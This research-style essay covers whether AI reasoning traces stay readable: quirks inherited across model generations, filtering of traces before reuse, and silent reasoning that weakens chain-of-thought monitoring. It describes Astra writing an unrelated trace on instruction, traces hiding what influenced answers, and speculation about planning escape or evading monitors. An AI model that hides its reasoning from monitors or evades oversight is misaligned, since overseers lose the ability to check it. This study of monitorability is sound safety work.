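R1-Zero is the best released example of a model whose traces weren't trained to be readable. It had no fine-tuning, and programs scored its answers, so it got no reward for pleasant prose that could have affected its traces. The early version of o3 is the next best example, but OpenAI has published only a few of its traces, and outsiders don't know what text it learned from before reinforcement learning.

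Both R1-Zero and the early o3 wrote traces that were harder to read than those of most released models, which supports Schoen's view of the direction of the effect. But nostalgebraist found the early o3 much harder to follow than R1-Zero. Neither model had much known pressure on its traces, so pressure is a poor explanation for the gap. Differences in the starting text, the tasks or the amount of training must account for most of it.

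The readable traces of Claude, Gemini and the later GPT models should count as very weak evidence either way. Training pressure may have kept them readable, or they may have stayed readable without it. Even when we know that a developer's grader saw a trace, we don't know what the model would have written if the grader hadn't seen it.

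## What successor models inherit from earlier traces

Anthropic fine-tunes new Claude models on transcripts from earlier ones, and other developers also train new models on old models' reasoning. A habit that arose by accident in one training run can therefore appear in models that never went through that run. This makes it harder to judge how reinforcement learning affects readability, because a model's strange or readable reasoning style may come from a predecessor rather than from its own reinforcement learning.

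### Routes between generations

When a developer uses a predecessor's traces for midtraining or supervised fine-tuning, the new model learns to predict the old text token by token, including any stray words. Distillation into a smaller model often works the same way, with a stronger model (the teacher) supplying traces for the smaller one (the student). In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each token, so it can pick up the teacher's habits without seeing any text the teacher wrote.

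A developer can also repeat the cycle, first training each new model on traces that the previous one wrote after reinforcement learning. 1a3orn expects strange text in one generation's traces to reappear in the next.

### How far odd usage can build up

Let *u*ₙ be the share of generation *n*'s traces that contain some odd usage. Suppose the next generation inherits a fraction *h* of that share and its own reinforcement learning adds *a*:

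$$u_{n+1} = h\,u_n + a$$

Usage stops changing when *u* = *hu* + *a*, so it settles at

$$u^* = \frac{a}{1-h}$$

The table shows what happens when each round of reinforcement learning adds 1% and the first model starts with no odd usage.

| Inherited fraction *h* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
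| 0.99 | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | No settling point |

Small additions accumulate without limit only if inheritance is nearly complete. Even with *h* at 0.99, odd usage would take about 69 rounds to reach half of all traces. The formula also implies that usage above the settling point will decline toward it. If a model had odd usage in 40% of its traces and *h* were 0.5, its successor would have it in 21% and the next model in 11.5%.

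The value of *h* depends partly on which traces developers reuse, which is often only those that reached the right answer. If odd traces succeed 50% of the time and plain ones 60%, this selection alone multiplies *h* by about five-sixths while odd traces are rare. That would lower *h* from 0.9 to 0.75 and the settling point from 10% to 4%. If the success rates were reversed, *h* would rise to 1.08 and the odd style would grow with each generation until it was common. Whether a style helps the model succeed therefore matters between runs, as well as deciding whether the style spreads within one.

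OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real feedback loop of this kind, though in answers rather than reasoning traces. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two-thirds of its goblin mentions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

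OpenAI then found many examples containing these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Reused outputs probably contributed to the increase. However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Because the reward originally favoured these words, this case doesn't show that a word can spread when the reward neither favours nor penalises it.

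### The words that OpenAI's models share

One of the words o3 repeated in its loops, "illusions", also appears in the GPT-5 fragment "Ear illusions". In November 2025, METR published excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in which the model evaluated whether to trust some stored solutions and flagged "banned crates or code illusions" as possible problems. ("Crates" are Rust code packages.) In context, "code illusions" seems to mean code that only looks valid.

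METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of the model. They came from research-engineering tasks, tests of whether the model would blackmail or harm people, and tests of its strategies for subverting oversight. METR found several instances of non-standard language like GPT-5's and limited evidence that the model used it less than GPT-5 did, but said the sample was too small for confident conclusions. "Illusions" is the only one of o3's well-known odd words in the published excerpts, so they provide very little evidence of a shared vocabulary.

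One explanation is that the three models share a base model, though outsiders can only guess whether they do. A shared base is not quite enough by itself, because some of o3's unusual words became more common during reinforcement learning. The base model would have to lead separate runs towards the same words. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, copies of Llama and Gemma trained on the same tasks seemed to develop different habits, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because those models were tiny. A base model with a slight preference for "illusions" could still lead several runs to that word if training amplifies whichever option is already more common. Similar tasks and graders could have the same effect.

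1a3orn favours the other main explanation, that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models largely on o3's traces or used them in midtraining. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand*, a trade-press article from August 2025, gives this some support, reporting that OpenAI trained GPT-5 using synthetic data generated by o3. But synthetic data can consist of problems and answers without any reasoning. OpenAI describes GPT-5's training data too generally to show whether it included o3's traces, listing public internet text, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

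GPT-5 seems more likely to have picked up the words by training on o3's output than to have inherited only a predisposition to them from a shared base. OpenAI could check this with checkpoints it presumably has. If the words came from o3's traces, GPT-5 should have used them as soon as it had trained on those traces, before its own reinforcement learning. If it inherited only a predisposition, the words should have become common gradually during reinforcement learning, as they did in o3. If they came from the traces, 1a3orn would be right to count o3 and the GPT-5 models as a single piece of evidence.

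### How closely students copy a teacher's style

Experiments with smaller models show that students copy their teachers' conspicuous habits very closely. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's style by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly. They made six blends from each of three pairs of models, and each blend attempted the same 4,000 mathematics problems. For each pair, they kept only the problems that all six blends had solved correctly, then trained three small students on the solutions. Within a pair, the students therefore saw correct solutions to the same problems, written in different styles.

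In all nine combinations of teacher pair and student, the students' use of reflective words such as "wait" and "recheck" closely followed the teacher's, which dropped sharply. In one pair, the teacher's use of these words fell to about a third at the first step away from the pure reasoning model, and to a fifth of that at the next step.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the inherited style in the students' weights. They found a small set of directions shared by the weight updates of students whose teachers still reasoned at length. Removing these directions cut reflective words to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level, so it may be possible to remove an inherited habit after training. But removing random directions of equal strength often reduced them nearly as much, which suggests that the edit was not very specific.

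A chemistry experiment gives a rough value for *h*. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict reaction products, using 40,000 traces from Moonshot's Kimi K3. They counted traces with backtracking phrases such as "let me reconsider".

| Source of the traces | Share that backtrack |
|---|---|
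| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on them | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after two rounds of self-training | 14.6% |

If we treat the fine-tuned student's rate as a weighted average of its old rate and its teacher's, the teacher's weight is (100 − 12.6)/(100 − 10.6), or about 0.98. With *h* at 0.98 and *a* at 1%, odd usage would eventually settle near 50%. The two later rounds, which selected or preferred the student's own correct answers, barely changed the inherited style.

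A leading model's *h* is probably lower. Aneesh and colleagues fine-tuned on one narrow task and tested on the same task, whereas a large developer mixes old traces with much other text and then trains for far longer. They also trained each configuration only once. The student may not have copied Kimi K3's usual style, because the researchers asked Kimi K3 for concise traces and showed it the correct product. The phrase "let me reconsider" is also much easier to copy than a slightly altered sense of "therefore".

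Models can also pick up habits through on-policy distillation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes Qwen3 students whose teachers reasoned before answering. When tested with reasoning switched off, the students often wrote stray thinking markers, in up to 69.9% of cases, while the base model and models trained with GRPO never did. The students' responses were also 2.72 to 5.82 times as long as the base model's. Filtering saved teacher traces would not have caught this habit, because the students learned it from the teachers' probabilities.

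### Readable habits pass on too

The formula applies to readable language as well as strange language. DeepSeek fixed R1-Zero's style by fine-tuning on a few thousand curated examples before it trained R1, and Yu and colleagues got clearer traces from the same outcome rewards after showing a model as few as two tidy examples. Claude's readable traces may be partly a result of the same process, whatever first made its predecessors' traces readable.

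This supports the training-details view, but only for a limited number of generations. If two families of models have the same *h* and the same *a*, each round multiplies the gap between them by *h*. After five rounds, 59% of the gap remains if *h* is 0.9, but only 3% if *h* is 0.5. An early advantage alone can't explain a gap that lasts for many generations, which also requires nearly complete inheritance or some continuing difference in training.

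The erosion view could also be right in the long run even if drift within any one run is slight, because successor models can inherit earlier drift. For that to happen, reinforcement learning would have to keep adding drift in the same direction, and new base models, fresh human text and filtering would have to remove little of it.

### Filtering traces before reuse

A developer can lower *h* by discarding hard-to-read traces before training on the rest. If a filter removes a share *q* of the hard-to-read traces and none of the readable ones, *h* falls to about *h*(1 − *q*) while hard-to-read traces are rare. If *h* starts at 0.9, a filter that catches 80% of them lowers it to 0.18, and usage settles at about 1.2% instead of 10%. Filtering doesn't change *a*, so it can't reduce usage below the 1% that each round of reinforcement learning adds.

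A commenter on 1a3orn's essay asked why OpenAI wouldn't have taken the obvious precaution of filtering out odd traces before training on them. The commenter suggested that perhaps it did, but almost every o3 transcript contained something odd. If an odd word appears at random once per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token trace has a 99% chance of containing at least one. Discarding every such trace would leave almost nothing to train on, so a developer would have to tolerate some oddity or rewrite the text. 1a3orn guessed that developers filter lightly and avoid heavy filtering because of the risk.

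Semantic drift is harder to filter because a trace with drifted words can look ordinary. Suppose a judge catches only 5% of the traces in which "verified" no longer means that the model has checked something. With *h* at 0.9, usage would still settle at about 6.9%. A word list wouldn't help much, because most uses of "verified" presumably keep the original meaning. OpenAI met a simple version of this problem with the goblins, when raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

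A successor that learns only from text can inherit a private meaning only if some pattern in the text conveys it, which gives some hope of detecting it. For example, if "verified" often appears in earlier traces without a preceding check, a new model can learn that usage. An auditor who compares thousands of traces could find the pattern too, even if a filter that scores one trace at a time would miss it.

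Rewriting keeps more data but may make the traces worse for teaching. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites work in which explanations written to fit a known answer made distillation less effective. It also cites work in which a mismatch with the learner offset the benefit of higher-quality traces. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer but rewrites the trace in the style of the student's own model family. That could stop phrasing from another company's models from spreading, but it would do little for GPT-5 if its model family already wrote in o3's style.

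### Leaving the traces out

Developers can also train a successor on its predecessor's actions without its reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, November 2026) tested this on software agents by fine-tuning students on a teacher's actions with the space for reasoning left empty. A KL penalty, calculated on the students' own responses, limited how far they moved from their original behaviour. When reasoning was switched back on, the students acted like the teacher but reasoned in their own style.

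| Student and source of training | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B, actions of Qwen3.6-27B plus short summaries of its reasoning | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna plus reasoning summaries | 7% | 48% |

All four rows are for AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Training on actions alone should bring *h* close to zero for reasoning style, including for drifted words that a filter would miss. But the smaller student scored nearly twice as high with the summaries as with actions alone, so leaving out all of the teacher's reasoning hurts performance. The summaries could carry some of the teacher's vocabulary, though a developer can check a short summary more easily than a long trace.

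Training without traces might also weaken a model's habit of reasoning in writing. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines this kind of loss during fine-tuning. The KL penalty in CoT-Proxy should help prevent it, but would also preserve any private usage the student already had. Kopiczko and colleagues designed the method mainly for learning from closed models that hide their reasoning. A large developer that used it to train a new model from its own older one would give up its best record of how the older model solved hard problems, and would still have to deal with whatever reinforcement learning added to the new model.

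## Whether the written text still carries the reasoning

A filter can check only the reasoning that a model writes down. If the model does more of its reasoning inside the network, its trace can stay in plain English and still leave out how it reached its answer. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing out any steps. This complicates the dispute over readability, because pressure to use fewer tokens may remove reasoning from the text without changing how the rest is worded.

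### When skipping a step is cheaper than shorthand

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many dependent steps it can compute without writing anything down. If each layer can do one step, a 60-layer network can do at most 60 dependent steps before it has to write something down for the next 60 steps to use.

A length penalty gives a model a reason to leave a step out of its trace if it can do that step silently. Suppose the step takes *n* tokens to write and the penalty is λ per token. If the model's chance of a right answer is *p*_written with the step and *p*_silent without it, leaving it out pays when

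$$\lambda n > p_{\text{written}} - p_{\text{silent}}$$

At a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, leaving out a 400-token step saves 0.02 in reward. A model that is right 90% of the time with the step and 80% without it would lose 0.10 by leaving it out, so it should keep writing the step. If better pretraining raises accuracy without the step to 89%, the loss is only 0.01 and the model should drop the step, even though the penalty hasn't changed. Clipping the grammar of the same step might save 100 tokens, or only 0.005.

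A more capable model may therefore have less use for dense shorthand. That supports the sceptics' case against a private language, but a monitor can't read the step whether it is silent or in shorthand. Silent reasoning also removes one of the few things that keep words accurate under outcome rewards. A model that has to read "the tank gains 5 litres a minute" to get the answer right loses reward if it misreads the sentence. Once it has worked out the answer silently, the sentence can be false or change its meaning without affecting the reward.

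### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a reasoning trace, and how well it can control what its trace looks like. Models reasoned better without a trace when their base model had lower perplexity, and some architectural changes also improved this ability.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so a model that predicts text better has a lower score. Developers usually measure a base model's perplexity on text it did not see in training, and larger models trained on more text generally score lower.

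Getting better at predicting text probably makes a model better at reasoning without writing out the steps, because pretraining data includes a huge number of results given without the working. For example, to predict the "408" that follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication inside the network, since the text has no intermediate steps before the answer.

Pretraining teaches a model to write like a person, but it also makes the model less dependent on writing, which is a problem for anyone who relies on pretraining to keep reasoning visible. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Neither measure tracks readability, so a model could score highly on both while writing flawless English.

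### Forty minutes of mathematics without working

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without written working. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

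These times describe how hard the problems are, not how long the model spent on them. In September the institute had estimated Astra's time horizon, the length of problem that a model has a 50% chance of solving, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI included both figures in Astra's system card but warned that contamination (test problems, or close copies, in the training data) may have inflated Astra's, since the model could have remembered some answers.

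Even without contamination, 40 minutes of mathematics isn't the same as 40 minutes of silent planning, because a student may spend most of that time looking for the right idea, which a model trained on thousands of similar problems may recognise at once.

### How uncertain the estimate is

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covered a wider range of tasks, with 37 benchmarks, 31 of which needed only a short answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so those couldn't show the limit of its ability. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how one treats these near-perfect scores.

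| Method | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 150 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra has saturated | 9 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |

The post's best guess for Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that nobody knows that Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and would say only that its horizon, if it has one, is probably above 8 minutes.

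The third method's own curve supports the objection. It gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes as roughly

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/18.7)^{0.55}}$$

That is about 80% for a 90-second task and 26% for a two-hour one, even though the method assumed that Astra would fail all the added tasks of two hours or more. With a curve this flat, a single time horizon also gives little information about which tasks the model can do.

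Astra's abilities are also very uneven. Without a written reasoning trace, it scored 89% on GPQA science questions and 77% on competition mathematics, but 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle. It followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. The institute's 40-minute result therefore applies to mathematics, and Astra's horizon for other kinds of silent reasoning could be far shorter or longer.

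Meaningless text sometimes improved performance. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The extra tokens can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, but they let the network do more calculations in parallel. The effect isn't reliable, since adding just ten numbers lowered the score on a test about scheming by 14 points. But it means that repetitive loops in a trace could help a model even if their words contribute nothing, and a person reading them couldn't tell what the network was computing.

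Commenters disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that even four minutes' worth of human planning is enough to consider escaping and to choose harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project if AI companies were moderately competent, but still found the trend extremely concerning. For now, the architecture supports the second commenter's view of long plans, because a plan that takes more dependent steps than the network has layers still has to pass through text or actions.

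### Recurrent depth

Developers can also raise that limit by changing the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, a design also known as looped transformers. In such a network, information passes through some of the layers several times before a token comes out. If a network has *L* layers and runs a block of *m* of them *r* times, its effective depth is

$$d = L + m(r - 1)$$

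If a network has 60 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times, its depth is 120. It can do twice as many dependent steps before writing anything, without more weights. These numbers are illustrative and aren't Astra's.

The results of the extra passes never become words, so no monitor can read them. Safety researchers told Fortune that this worried them, although the method can also make a model cheaper to run. A small amount of looping is still a poor substitute for a long trace, because a 1,000-token trace gives the original 60-layer network up to 60,000 layers of sequential computation, though much of a real trace doesn't add to that sequence.

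Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent. The company says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

### What is missing from Astra's traces

The system card supports the idea that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in a trace, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. These included tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't move its working into the answer. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to users.

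Length doesn't explain all of the loss of monitorability. In one health test, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt changed the overall pattern of Astra's answers, but its traces contained what looked like independent medical reasons. Longer traces didn't fix this, and a person could read every sentence without learning what had influenced the model. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the trace would have missed that evidence.

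In another example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else in its trace. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace was readable but unrelated to the answer. The question only requires recalling a fact, so this isn't evidence of much hidden reasoning. On harder problems that require a trace, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

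The UK institute also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand its traces, but they contain more unclear phrases. The institute expects that some of these phrases, such as the names of classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, would make sense with the right context, but that others would not. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra writes less legibly in the later turns of a long task.

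These observations count against the hope that the wording will stay intact when models reason silently. They fit a model that has stopped writing certain steps less well than they fit Schoen's prediction that traces will become terser and use some words in private ways. But an unclear phrase could come from compression, semantic drift or vocabulary inherited from an earlier model, and the institute's description doesn't show which.

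### Which changes come from outcome training

The growth in unwritten reasoning probably comes mostly from pretraining and architecture. A base model's perplexity, which developers can measure before any reinforcement learning, is linked to its ability to reason silently. This suggests that much of the ability exists before reinforcement learning begins. Outcome training can still add to it, because it rewards a right answer whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. On some of Yu and colleagues' puzzle tasks, models trained to answer immediately did as well as models trained to reason first.

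The evidence points more towards reinforcement learning as the source of models' control over their traces, but OpenAI's March 2026 and November studies differ on whether such training makes models better at shaping their traces on instruction. OpenAI saw Astra's control increase during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that this involved no significant direct grading of traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause it. The statement about architecture covers only control, so recurrent depth could still be a cause of Astra's stronger silent reasoning. OpenAI also found that control and silent reasoning rose together, which makes them hard to separate.

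Astra's shorter traces probably have more than one cause. Stronger pretraining makes some written steps unnecessary, and any reward for brevity then encourages the model to omit them. Outcome rewards alone are a less likely explanation, since Guan and colleagues found that monitorability did not deteriorate during two earlier reinforcement learning runs and mostly varied with trace length. Removing a length penalty would give the model one less reason to omit steps, but it could still do them without writing them down.

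Of the changes, the compressed style and unclear phrases are the most likely to come from reinforcement learning, including that of earlier models if Astra trained on their traces. A model with lower perplexity predicts ordinary text better, which gives it no obvious reason to write less clearly. But lower perplexity could contribute indirectly, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps depends less on its written words making sense.
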